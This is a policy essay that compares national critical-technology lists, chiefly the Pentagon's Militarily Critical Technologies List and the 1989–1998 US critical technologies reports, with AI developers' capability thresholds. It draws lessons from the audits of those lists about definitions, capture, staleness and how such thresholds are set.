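# What national critical technology lists teach about setting dangerous AI capability thresholds

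## Critical technology lists and AI capability thresholds: what they are and why they are compared

A critical technology is one that a government has declared essential to national security or prosperity. Governments have compiled lists of them since the late 1970s. The US Defense Department began a long technical list, the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL), in 1980, and the White House has published a much shorter one, the Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) list, since 2020. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union have their own. *A Framework for Identifying Critical Technologies* (Naik, 2024), a paper for the Indian policy institute Takshashila, found that most of the lists include artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors.

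Since late 2023, AI companies have drawn up a different kind of list, made up of abilities that an AI model might develop, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each ability has a capability threshold, which describes the level at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards or stop. These thresholds are about three years old, while the government lists go back more than forty years. Auditors and scholars have recorded where the government lists went wrong, so people who set AI thresholds may be able to learn from them.

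### Dual use and the purposes of a list

Many of the technologies on government lists are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A fast computer can forecast the weather or do the calculations for a nuclear weapon, and computers received particular attention in early US export controls for that reason, according to NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*. NNCTA, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, was a one-year American pilot project on how to analyse such technologies. In AI, "dual-use" has a wider sense and refers to capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses. A model's skill in biological research could speed up drug discovery and also make a biological weapon easier to build, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out. The Forum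 is an industry body, so it is describing the practice of its own members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A government can use a technology list to identify what the country should promote with research money, training or visas, to identify what it should keep from its rivals, or to warn of danger.

American officials usually speak of the first two together, as promoting and protecting. *The Technology Promotion and Protection Decision Tool* (Foran, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) says the US government has hundreds of approaches to promotion and protection, enough that the Defense Department needed help choosing among them. The two aims conflict. NNCTA cites an assessment that compulsory secrecy during the Second World War protected sensitive inventions but also kept many of them from the market and limited the later work that built on them, with effects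 that lasted until at least 1960.

A warning differs from both because the danger does not depend on which country holds the technology. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if all its users live in the developer's country.

### Priority lists and control lists

A priority list names the technologies a government cares about and has no legal effect by itself. For example, the August 2026 edition of the CET list (White House, 2026) names 14 fields, from directed energy to space technologies, and directs agencies to work on maintaining US leadership in them through their own research. Its AI field has twelve subfields, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The list does not specify how large or capable a model must be to count, and such a cutoff is unnecessary because no company breaks a law by ignoring the list.

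In this comparison, "priority list" means only a list that shows what a government cares about. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), the previous edition, fits that meaning, though it warns against reading it as "a priority list" for policy or funding. Being listed did not entitle a field to money.

Such a list can also gain force when another rule refers to it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the White House had used the CET list to try to attract scientists and engineers. An executive order on AI included provisions to ease the visa process for experts in critical and emerging technologies.

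A control list has legal force from the start. Anyone exporting a listed item needs a licence, which the government may refuse. NNCTA traces these controls to dual use: a government that cannot ban a technology at home, because civilians need it, can still restrict its sale abroad. Exporters and customs officers have to know exactly which items are controlled, so the list gives a parameter, the measurable value at which the controls start to apply. For computers, the parameter might be a processing speed, and a seller would need a licence only for computers above that speed.

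Changing a control list takes a legal act. To make it easier to sell drones to allies, President Trump used an executive order to direct the change, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule in January 2026 to carry it out.

### How one AI threshold works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two in late 2023, and more than a dozen other companies have followed.

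The frameworks leave out most AI risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they suit risks with four features: the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines already do; the harm would be severe and widespread; there is a credible, even if unlikely, path to it; and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. Each Forum member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

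In the simplest biological case, setting a threshold starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. Someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the know-how. Analysts break the process into tasks and work out which ones a model could help with. The resulting threshold describes what the model can do. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with that sort of basic training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

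The developer then tests for uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with other available tools. In a hypothetical test, two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in the real process, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine. If 10% of the search-engine group and 12% of the model group finish, the uplift is two percentage points. If the figures are 10% and 60%, it is fifty. An uplift of fifty points would alarm anyone, but the threshold's wording doesn't specify where between two and fifty uplift becomes "significant". Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because a capability threshold of this kind has no parameter, somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it.

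The result also depends on what the tester compares the model with. Suppose that five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the best tool already on the market. Each model adds little to the one before it, but the fifth adds ten points over a baseline fixed before the first. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". As of mid-2025, Anthropic measured its models, before any safeguards, against a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Microsoft, Meta and Amazon assessed what a model added to existing tools. However, a developer that keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful competitors.

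If the model crosses the threshold, the developer needs safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Some guard against misuse. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones, with exemptions for users it trusts. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief could run a copy without any filter. In the security plans on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes giving staff only temporary access to the weights, and only after a colleague approves it.

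Dual use makes it hard for the first sort of safeguard to stop misuse without also blocking legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask some of the same questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on that model by about 85% to reduce false positives (harmless requests that the filter stopped). Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

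The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that has reached its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition applies while the model is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. This if-then approach requires certain protections once a model has a certain ability. It is appealing because nobody has to agree on when the ability will arrive, and the developer avoids paying for safeguards years too early or starting on them too late.

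Some of a developer's promises bind it more than others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research institute's outside analysis of the current policy, distinguishes Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry as a whole. Anthropic commits to the protections described above whatever its competitors do. It only recommends that developers give a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

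### Why the comparison needs justifying, and four questions for every list

Most critical technology lists name technologies a country wants to have, whereas AI thresholds name capabilities a developer must guard against. The two can cover the same science. The White House's 2026 list includes synthetic biology and the engineering of viral systems as areas in which the United States should lead, and virology is among the subjects that Anthropic's filters block. Mistakes also have different consequences. A government that leaves a field off a priority list may fund it late, but can add it at the next revision. If a developer sets its biological threshold too high, it could, in the worst case, learn of the mistake only when an outbreak occurs.

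Control lists are more like AI capability thresholds, because an item that crosses the line triggers a rule. But the item is usually one that the country is glad to have and wants to deny to others, and a government imposes the rule on exporters, whereas AI companies wrote the first capability thresholds for themselves. An older list's failure is therefore evidence about a newer list only if the cause of that failure is also present in the newer one. Four questions help to determine whether it is.

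1. Who compiled the list, and by what definition? In a 1989 law the US Congress defined critical technologies as those "essential for the United States to develop" for long-term national security or economic prosperity, which rules out very little. More than thirty years later NNCTA judged that the country still had no operational definition. Bimber and Popper (1994), in *What is a Critical Technology?*, proposed three tests, which Naik summarises: a definition should be policy-relevant, discriminating and reproducible. In other words it should help someone decide something, it should leave things out, and a different committee that applied it should arrive at much the same list. The 2024 CET list would have trouble with the last of these. Specialists from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices put forward what their own organisations thought might be critical, and a different 18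 might well have put forward something else.

2. Who gained from its contents? Capture is the shaping of a list by those who gain from what is on it or left off it. Past lists were often little more than reflections of stakeholder interests, in NNCTA's view. This need not involve bad faith. Popper (1998), in *Critical Technologies*, summarised interviews with managers from 39 American firms, who named different technologies depending on whether they spoke for their company or as technically literate members of the public. In the second role they gave far more room to energy, the environment and living systems. Which way the interest pulls depends on the purpose of the list. A firm that hopes for research money wants its technology on a promotion list, and an exporter wants its product off a control list. An AI developer that has to pay for safeguards has a reason to prefer a high threshold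 or a lenient test.

3. How did the compilers keep it current? Staleness is the gap between what a list says and the present state of the technology. A processing speed that once marked out a weapons laboratory's machine can end up on an office desk, and the White House itself wants to remove or simplify outdated export controls. Better forecasting is unlikely to close the gap: NNCTA gives the example of solar energy, whose price in 2019 was already below what experts had expected for 2030. A threshold that describes what a novice can do with a model should age more slowly than a speed, although the tests behind it may not. The pace of revision differs a great deal. The committee behind the CET list had to update it at least every two years, while Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. Frequent revision keeps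 a list fresh, and it also gives a developer more occasions to move a threshold that its models are approaching.

4. Which decision depended on it? Naik contrasts critical technologies with critical minerals, the subject of a 1939 American law. There the government knew what it was short of and what would happen in a war without it, and so it could stockpile the mineral or find another source. With a critical technology it is often unclear what the country lacks or what harm would follow, and therefore what anyone should do. A frontier safety framework looks better on this point, since the decision is part of the text: without sufficient safeguards there is no release. The evidence to look for is a model that a developer held back, or a safeguard that it added, because of a threshold.

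## The Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, 1976 to 2013

The Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) is the best documented of the older lists because congressional auditors reviewed it repeatedly over three decades. It falls between a priority list and a control list, since it gave parameters as a control list does but did not require exporters to get a licence. The Defense Department wrote it as technical advice for licensing officials, especially those at the Commerce Department, which keeps the control list for dual-use goods. Specialists likewise write AI capability thresholds for other people to act on.

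### The case for guarding know-how

The thinking behind the list goes back to a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon had asked the task force to identify every area of technology that deserved the strongest feasible protection. For *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the task force instead studied four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics) and looked for what they had in common.

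All four subcommittees concluded that "design and manufacturing know-how", the detailed knowledge of how to make things, most needed protection. A country that learns to make jet engines, instead of just buying one, can go on to make better ones, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back. The task force thought that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how to manufacture it. It ranked 17 ways technology passes between countries, with the sale of a complete working factory at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. It admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", although subcommittees from very different industries had agreed closely on the order.

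The task force thought officials were spending their time on the wrong cases. The government received more than 200 licence requests a day and seemed to give a routine product sale as much attention as a deal to teach a foreign firm how to build something. Without agreed criteria, officials had to review applications one by one. The task force wanted the Defense Department to write down which technologies mattered and why. Officials could then clear most sales quickly, perhaps after a first sort by computer, and drop the controls on products of no direct military significance.

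The task force also expected such guidance to go out of date. It called a technological lead "extremely perishable". When two countries were both improving a technology step by step, the gap between them would narrow, and export controls could only delay this. Controls worked best for sudden advances that few people yet understood. The task force therefore recommended that standing committees from government and industry continuously update the guidance.

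The task force's membership raises the question of industry capture. The chairman was an executive vice president of Texas Instruments. Industry executives chaired all four subcommittees and outnumbered the officials on each, with members from Boeing, Lockheed, General Electric, Intel and Motorola among others. Lifting controls on ordinary products would have helped such firms sell more of them. But the task force also asked for tighter control over factory deals and technical training, which firms sold too. It complained that some companies handed over know-how in return for cash or the promise of exclusive access to a Communist market. Firms that refused such deals stood to gain if the government stopped their competitors from making them. The executives therefore had reasons to favor both looser and tighter controls, and their presence on the task force is weak evidence that they biased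 its advice.

### The legal duty and the first complaints

By March 1979 the Defense Department was leading an effort to identify the most critical technologies, according to *Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That September Congress made the work a legal duty. *Public Law 96-72* (1979), the original text of the Export Administration Act, called for special emphasis on controlling technology and goods that help transfer it.

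*The Export Administration Act of 1979*, in its later amended form, gave the Secretary of Defense the main responsibility for a list of militarily critical technologies and named four things to emphasise:

- "arrays" of design and manufacturing know-how
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing, which the task force had described as the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line
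- goods that come with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them
- keystone equipment that would give away how the United States designs and makes a military system

The first three are the task force's categories, almost word for word. A technology belonged on the list only if the controlled countries (mainly Communist ones) did not have it and could not get it elsewhere, and if exporting it would permit "a significant advance" in one of their military systems. Congress did not quantify "significant", a word that also leaves room for judgement in Anthropic's biological threshold.

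The Act required a list specific enough to guide any official who dealt with export licences. The Commerce and Defense Departments were to merge its items into the control list, and the President would settle disagreements. The Act also required the Defense Department to keep removing items that were no longer critical.

The Defense Department published the first edition of the list in 1980. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) found that the government was carefully examining fewer than one in 17 of the export license applications it processed. In high-technology cases, Commerce could not make a credible recommendation because it lacked the information to assess the military risk. The list was supposed to supply that information, but officials at Commerce and the State Department, along with private industry, told the auditors that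 it was not specific enough to serve as a practical daily guide.

In July 1982 the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the Reagan administration had proposed expanding the list as part of a package to slow the flow of military technology to the Soviet Union. A longer list might have kept more technology from the Soviets, but it would not have made the existing entries more precise.

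The other half of the task force's proposal, fewer controls on ordinary goods, also made slow progress. GAO saw little reason to keep licensing most low-technology products and proposed ending the requirement for many of them. It later noted that both houses of Congress had considered the idea but rejected it in favour of another GAO recommendation.

### How an entry was made

From the start, the Defense Department paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, to develop and maintain the list. The institute divided the work among technology working groups, one for each of the list's 20 sections, such as aeronautics, electronics or marine systems. Each group included experts from government, industry and universities.

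Each group of experts started from the latest edition of its section and added, removed or changed entries. For each technology, the group had to choose a parameter and the value at which the technology became militarily critical. If the laser group agreed that a type of laser mattered to an adversary only above a given power, it would write a datasheet that described the laser, named power as the parameter, gave the value and explained the technical issues that shaped the laser's development. By 2013 the list had more than 500 datasheets, from two on biomedical technology to nearly 80 on lasers, optics and sensors.

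The institute instructed the groups to reach consensus. The draft then went to 20 parts of the Defense Department for validation, which was meant to catch errors and omissions. Finally, the programme issued a restricted version and a public version of the section.

Each working group also wrote a section of a companion to the MCTL, the Developing Science and Technologies List. The MCTL covered technologies of near-term concern, and the companion covered those further off so that they would not surprise military planners.

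Two problems arose before any reviewer saw a draft. The experts were volunteers, and several chairs told GAO that some of the experts they selected took part only informally, or not at all, because of other work. The groups also did not share a definition of "militarily critical". One chair defined the term for the whole group, while others let members interpret it themselves. A list compiled this way would probably not pass Bimber and Popper's test of reproducibility.

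### What the auditors found in 2006

GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) examined how the department updated the two lists and who used them. GAO studied the last five section updates, interviewed the chairs responsible for 10 sections, and compared ten years of update dates with the programme's targets. It also interviewed officials from 19 of the 20 bodies that had to validate the drafts.

Eight of the 19 said they or their organisations lacked the expertise to judge whether the lists were complete or accurate. Five said they received the updates but did not comment on them. The programme's managers assumed that any of the 20 reviewers who did not reply within 30 days agreed with the draft, so a draft could pass even if no reviewer had read it.

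The list's managers did not tell reviewers what had changed since the last edition or what to look for. One reviewer did not know whether to confirm that the listed technologies needed controlling or only to check that the parameters were accurate. The managers nevertheless told GAO that the process was working well, citing how seldom reviewers commented.

These figures come from the reviewers' own accounts. Few officials would exaggerate their own ignorance to an auditor, so the number who lacked the necessary expertise is more likely to be above eight than below it. An outside review of an AI developer's test results could fail in the same way if nobody records whether the reviewer read the results and knew enough to object.

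The list was also out of date. The programme aimed to update every section at least once every four years, or about five sections a year, but it updated one in the 2004 fiscal year and four in 2005. Nine of the 20 sections had not changed since 1996, including those on weapons, communications and biological warfare. The biomedical section did not yet exist. The chair of the electronics group acknowledged that the MCTL still described microprocessors as militarily critical at levels the Commerce Department had already stopped controlling.

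The managers blamed frequent changes of leadership for part of the delay. They had planned an independent assessment in 2005 in response to complaints from users, but nobody completed it. Instead, one of the programme's own officials reviewed the process and blamed a shortage of money and a lack of support from senior leaders. The budget of about $2 million a year was small for 20 fields of technology, but that does not explain why the managers failed to tell reviewers what had changed.

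### Who ignored the list, and why

The Act required the list for export licensing, so licensing officials were its main intended readers. But the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which represents the Pentagon in export decisions, did not use it for individual licences or for proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls. DTSA officials found the list too broad, out of date and hard to navigate. Commerce Department officials did not use it either, and relied on DTSA's judgement.

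The Air Force went further. In 1996 it told its staff not to use the MCTL to inform export decisions or to judge how important a military technology was. The instruction, which was still in force ten years later, covered intelligence analysts, investigators and security engineers as well as export specialists. They could use the list only to look up what a technology was. 1996 was also the last year in which every section of the list was updated. Either the Air Force thought even the new edition was out of date, or it never reconsidered after that edition appeared.

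Other readers' complaints were hard to satisfy together. The Commerce Department found the list too broad. The Army's director of export policy found it too focused on components and materials, and wanted it to name whole weapon systems. Navy officials sometimes started with the list but relied on their own licensing databases, and a senior Navy official thought it was not worth the time and effort that went into it.

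The companion list fared worse. Officials at the Office of Naval Research and the Navy's research laboratories had not heard of it. The Army's research office knew of it but found it too broad, and the list's assessments seldom matched those of the Army's own experts.

Offices that needed to know what was critical therefore made their own lists. In 2005, one Pentagon directorate finished a series of studies that used a different definition and named more than 1,400 critical technologies. It suggested that the MCTL's managers consider adding some of them, but the managers did not coordinate the two lists. DTSA kept a "Top Ten" of emerging technologies, and the Army developed a programme to identify the critical technologies in its own weapons projects.

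The Defense Department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, which included asking users what they needed and deciding what the list was for. But it said it planned no action beyond what it had already done or scheduled, because its 2005 action plan covered most of the points. GAO was unconvinced. The department had written that plan without DTSA or Commerce, the two bodies the list was mainly meant to inform.

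### Repair and collapse

GAO's follow-up audit, *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), describes a serious attempt to repair the list. The department asked users what they wanted, added a search engine, and doubled the budget to $4 million in the 2007 fiscal year, which the managers considered the right amount. In October 2008 it issued a formal instruction that cut the update cycle from four years to two and called for a method of judging criticality that used objective criteria and gave repeatable results. The instruction also directed DTSA to consult the list when it processed licence requests.

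The money did make the list more current. The programme updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009, and every section at least once in the six years after the first audit.

But licensing officials still did not use the list. DTSA continued without it despite the instruction, and officials at DTSA, Commerce and State all said it was not specific enough for their needs. If the main obstacle had been that the list was out of date, officials should have used it more after 2009. This evidence is imperfect, because the list was current only briefly, and the sections on information systems and information security, both fast-moving fields, received only one full update in those six years. Still, the complaint about specificity dated from 1982, when the list was two years old and could hardly have been out of date.

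Commerce officials thought that part of the list might have to be classified if it were made specific enough to serve licensing well, and Pentagon staff who protect weapons from tampering said much the same. Exact parameters help officials decide more license cases, but they can also reveal to an adversary where an important military advantage begins.

In March 2011 the managers took the public version of the list off the internet because they worried that people would base decisions on outdated entries. They updated no sections that year. Funding then fell to $1.49 million in fiscal year 2012, and the department disbanded the working groups. The restricted version stayed online with a notice that it was no longer meant to support technology decisions. Four sections that the groups had revised after 2009 never reached users.

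In 2012 the programme updated only its section on space systems. The department needed the update to meet a deadline for a report to Congress on the risks of a proposal to move some satellite parts from the State Department's list of controlled weapons to the Commerce Department's less strict list.

At its peak the budget came to less than $8,000 a year for each datasheet, so the department, which spent billions on weapons, could have afforded to continue the programme. The programme probably lacked a powerful user who would have fought for it. Commerce and State officials told GAO that the suspension had not hampered their licensing work. That is strong evidence that their decisions did not depend on the list, but not that the decisions were good, because the officials were judging their own work and the effects of a wrongly approved export might not appear for years.

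### The staff who relied on it

People outside licensing also used the list, although the Act had not mentioned them. Some worked on anti-tamper protection, which makes it harder for an adversary to take apart and copy a weapon that the United States has exported or lost in battle. In 2006 these officials called the list a starting point at best. By 2013 they had built it into a software tool that helped managers of weapons projects decide which components to protect. They liked the idea of the MCTL, but complained that some entries were out of date by the time the programme published them.

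The Defense Security Service, which watches for attempts to obtain restricted information from defence contractors, used the list to categorise the technologies that foreign agents sought. If one contractor reports a suspicious request for infrared sensors and another reports one for thermal cameras, analysts can spot a pattern only if both reports go under the same heading. Unlike most users, the service needed only broad descriptions, not precise parameters. It first used the MCTL for its 2011 report on foreign targeting, and updates to the list stopped that year. A Pentagon database of sensitive components also used the list's headings, so that two projects with the same technology would give it the same protection.

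These uses show that the list's value lay in its headings, which go out of date much more slowly than parameters. Its most consistent users wanted a shared vocabulary, whereas licensing officials wanted a line between what to allow and what to refuse.

The outdated list was also more dangerous because people still relied on it. A representative of a federally funded research centre told GAO that its staff still consulted the MCTL when deciding what scientific work to publish, because they had found nothing as easy to use. A researcher who didn't find a new technique on an old list might publish something sensitive.

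### Experts or a written list

By 2013 the debate had become whether licensing officials needed a written list at all. DTSA had 50 engineers and an informal network of experts across the department, the defence industry and research organisations. Its officials described the MCTL as a static product that was hard to keep current. They thought it was easier to get an up-to-date description of a fast-moving technology from an expert who regularly talks to industry than from a reference work.

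An official from the list's own programme replied that informal consultation leaves no record of why the department considered a technology critical, so nobody can learn from the decision later. It also does not ensure that officials apply objective criteria or would reach the same answer twice.

Both criticisms are plausible, but neither side offered a test. The department could easily have run one by giving the same 20 export applications to two separate groups of experts and to two officials who had only the list, then counting how often the two groups agreed with each other and how often the two officials did. The managers' claim that the list was repeatable was also weaker than they implied, because their own working groups had used different definitions of "militarily critical". The 2008 instruction called for a repeatable method, which suggests that the programme had not had one.

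The two methods also drew on many of the same people. In 2006 DTSA was already consulting specialists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, some of whom may also have helped to write the MCTL. When the working groups disbanded, DTSA said that it had lost nothing, because its own technical groups drew on the same pool of experts. The list's advantage was therefore its availability rather than better knowledge. Other people could consult it, including a project manager who did not have 50 engineers to ask.

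A written record also makes industry capture easier to detect. DTSA's engineers kept up to date partly by consulting industry, which has an interest in getting licences. Company experts also sat on the MCTL's working groups, but readers could see the resulting parameters and ask who gained from them, whereas advice given by phone leaves no record to examine. The missing record is a weakness of the informal method, but neither GAO audit examined whether companies had slanted their advice to DTSA.

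AI developers face a similar choice when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that has no numerical parameter. A small group of experts can take account of a new test result the day it arrives, but unless they write down their reasons, nobody outside the group can tell whether they would have judged last year's model the same way.

### What became of the duty to keep a list

GAO recommended in 2013 that the Defense Department either find and fund a way to meet users' needs or ask to be released from the duty to keep the list. That duty already had an unusual legal basis, because the authority granted by the 1979 Act had lapsed in August 2001 and presidents had since kept the Act's provisions in effect by executive order.

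Two years later, defense officials told GAO auditors that they no longer updated the MCTL and were still deciding whether to seek release from the requirement to maintain it (*Critical Technologies*, 2015). Others in the department were using the State and Commerce control lists instead. The Defense Security Service had written its own replacement, the Industrial Base Technology List, partly because the MCTL left out fields such as agriculture. Its counterintelligence staff updated the new list continually.

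GAO has since marked all three of its 2013 recommendations as implemented, including the one about seeking release. It withholds its reasons, describing them as classified for one recommendation and sensitive for the other two, so the public record does not show what the department decided.

The U.S. Code (2015) still included the section of the Act that required the department to keep the list. A later edition records that Congress repealed the Act's declarations of policy in August 2018. That repeal very probably ended the duty to keep the list. By then the department had been without a current list for seven years.

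## The national critical technologies reports, 1989 to 1998

The MCTL was used to keep technology away from military rivals. In the late 1980s, Congress also began asking for lists of technologies that the United States should develop itself. These lists set priorities, so their compilers had less reason to be exact. The lists are a good test case because the White House produced four reports under one law and changed its method along the way, while other bodies published their own lists.

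### A limit of 30 and no test

During the 1980s, Japanese companies rose quickly and unexpectedly in microelectronics, robotics and advanced materials. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Trends in Science and Technology Critical to US Prosperity*, American policymakers hoped that regular reviews would help them decide where to invest. The reviews would cover the technologies behind future growth and how the United States compared with other countries in them.

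In 1989 Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico insisted that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) give Congress a list of technologies that deserved federal investment. Lewis Branscomb later wrote in *What's Next for Technology Policy?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the idea began as a way to plan defence spending and became a search for whatever commercial industry needed to compete.

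Congress required the reports in Public Law 101-189, the defence authorisation act of November 1989, which amended the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*. A panel of 13 experts, seven from the federal government and six from industry and higher education, had to report every two years and could name at most 30 technologies.

The National Academies later wrote that the law did not define critical technologies exactly. The law included the broad phrase about long-term security or prosperity, but a technology met that standard whenever "the panel determines" that it did, so two panels could have named entirely different technologies and both complied. The limit of 30 did not force hard choices either, because Congress did not restrict how broad an entry could be, and a panel that wanted to include 40 technologies could merge them under 30 headings.

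Congress was much more exacting about what the panel should report on each technology than about how to choose the technologies. For each one, it wanted the panel's reasons for choosing it, the state of development at home and abroad, and an estimate of the research that the federal government, the states, industry and universities were doing. It also wanted to know where the United States lagged behind its main trading partners and which technologies those partners were targeting.

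### How the compilers chose

The Defense Department had made its own list earlier. Pennisi reported in *Surveys Fail To Achieve Consensus On Global Technology Leadership* that Congress gave Leo Young, a staff specialist at the department, four months to pick about 20 technologies crucial to national security and assess how the United States ranked in each. The result was apparently the plan the department sent to Congress on 15 March 1989. Air Force Magazine's *The Twenty-Two Most Critical Technologies* printed the list, which ranged from microelectronic circuits to biotechnology and already included machine intelligence.

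The department revised the plan every year. The 1990 edition (summarised in Air Force Magazine, 1990) added high-energy-density materials, meaning explosives and propellants. By 1991 the list was down to 21 entries, but it was no narrower. The 1989 plan had an entry for preparing gallium arsenide and similar compounds, which are alternatives to silicon in fast electronics. By 1991 that entry had become part of "semiconductor materials and microelectronic circuits". Fibre optics and integrated optics had become "photonics", and flexible manufacturing was new.

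The national panel released its first report in March 1991 and named 22 technologies. GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992), an audit Bingaman requested, examined how the panel, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department had used information about other countries to draw up their lists. The panel included people from AT&T Bell Laboratories, the defence contractor Martin Marietta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its members relied on government briefings, agency experts, private associations and one another. They found their own discussions very valuable, but the information they received was often too general. People who worked on the three lists described their handling of foreign information as "very informal and unstructured". This was a serious weakness for the panel, because it was legally supposed to make detailed comparisons with other countries.

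A better source had existed from 1984 to 1990, when the Defense Intelligence Agency ran Project Socrates. The project was supposed to track how many years other countries were ahead of or behind the United States in particular technologies. Officially, it ended because of budget cuts, but people involved told GAO that it lost most of its support because senior officials thought its reports promoted an "industrial policy", in which the government favours chosen industries. An administration worried about that may also have been comfortable with a list too broad to favour any industry.

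The research organisation RAND helped with the background research for the 1993 report and co-wrote the 1995 one with OSTP. By then the method was more formal. The White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995) describes how a candidate list went to all the relevant federal agencies for comment and then to a group of presidential advisers and senior officials for approval. The agencies were to check the status and relative importance of each technology. They were also to fill gaps and make sure the most important applications were included, two tasks that could only make the list longer.

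A candidate qualified if it met any one of eight criteria, five economic and three military. The most selective criterion was that companies would invest too little without federal help, because the research was too risky or no single firm could recover its cost. But a technology that failed this test could still qualify because it helped one American industry stay competitive. The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features together in a risk, including severity and speed, which excludes much more.

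Another criterion was partly circular. A technology could qualify by supporting a goal in the administration's May 1994 memorandum on research priorities, and the White House presented the finished report as a statement of priorities for federal research.

The final list had 27 areas in seven categories: energy, environmental quality, information and communication, living systems, manufacturing, materials, and transportation. Nearly every large field of engineering fits into at least one of these categories.

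For the 1998 report, OSTP dropped the committee and asked RAND to interview people in industry. *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998) describes long conversations at 39 firms, usually with one senior executive at a time. The researchers asked which technologies were critical to the firm or its industry, what "critical" meant, and how well the United States was doing. The report identified five areas: software, microelectronics and telecommunications, advanced manufacturing, materials, and sensors and imaging.

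### Three lists from the same months

Between November 1990 and the spring of 1991, the Army, the Defense Department and the national panel all had lists in circulation. A National Academies committee was then studying which technologies would matter to ground warfare in the next century, and it compared the three lists with its own work in *Comparison of Technology Lists*. It warned that the lists were not directly comparable, because there was no standard way to classify technologies and each list had its own purpose. The entries on materials show most clearly how purpose affected the lists.

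| List | Purpose | Entries | Treatment of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, November 1990 | Superiority of Army weapons | 13 | One entry, which included vehicle armour and soldiers' body armour |
| Defense Department, 1991 | Superiority of all US weapons | 21 | Separate entries for composites, for explosives and propellants, and for semiconductors |
| National panel, March 1991 | National security and economic prosperity | 22 | Five entries, including ceramics and high-performance metals |

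The Army also listed neuroscience, which covered sleep and soldiers' reactions to harsh environments, and the Defense Department did not. None of these differences is a mistake, since an army has more use for research on sleep than a car manufacturer does. But the differences do mean that anyone who calls a technology critical has to say what it is critical for, and that a list made for one purpose may mislead a reader who uses it for another.

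The lists were also too broad. The Army's 13 entries contained more than 70 narrower technology areas, and nine of the 13 each covered all or most of a field in the committee's study. The committee thought the entries were too broad to help the Army focus its research, and that a list meant for action would have to be as specific as the 70 narrower areas. The Defense Department's 21 entries together covered roughly the same subjects as the entire study.

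The committee narrowed its list from over a hundred technologies to nine by asking each of its specialist groups to nominate one or two. It listed terahertz devices, for example, where the Defense Department had listed microelectronics in general. But the limit on nominations introduced a bias, because it might exclude a strong field's third-best technology while keeping a weak field's best.

### Vagueness, fashion and breadth

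Mogee reviewed the first wave of reports for the National Academy of Engineering's *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991) and found that most contained little or no original research. The compilers applied written criteria, but the criteria were very general and the reports included little detail on how the compilers had applied them. One criterion was that a technology could cause revolutionary improvements in products. Mogee asked how the compilers had established that, when companies that stake their business on such predictions are often wrong.

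She also doubted that agreement between experts proved much. The reports had converged on a fairly small number of fields, which might mean that those fields would decide future competition, or only that they were fashionable. Experts who read the same journals and sit on the same committees will agree in either case, so the lists alone cannot show which explanation is right. Finding out would require checking later which listed technologies had mattered and which important ones the lists had missed.

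Mogee's most damaging objection was that the lists hardly narrowed anything, because trying to lead in every listed field would amount to trying to dominate across the board. The lists also contained little about how much new money the fields needed, who should provide it or what results to expect. She thought these weaknesses were inherent in this kind of exercise, not the result of careless work.

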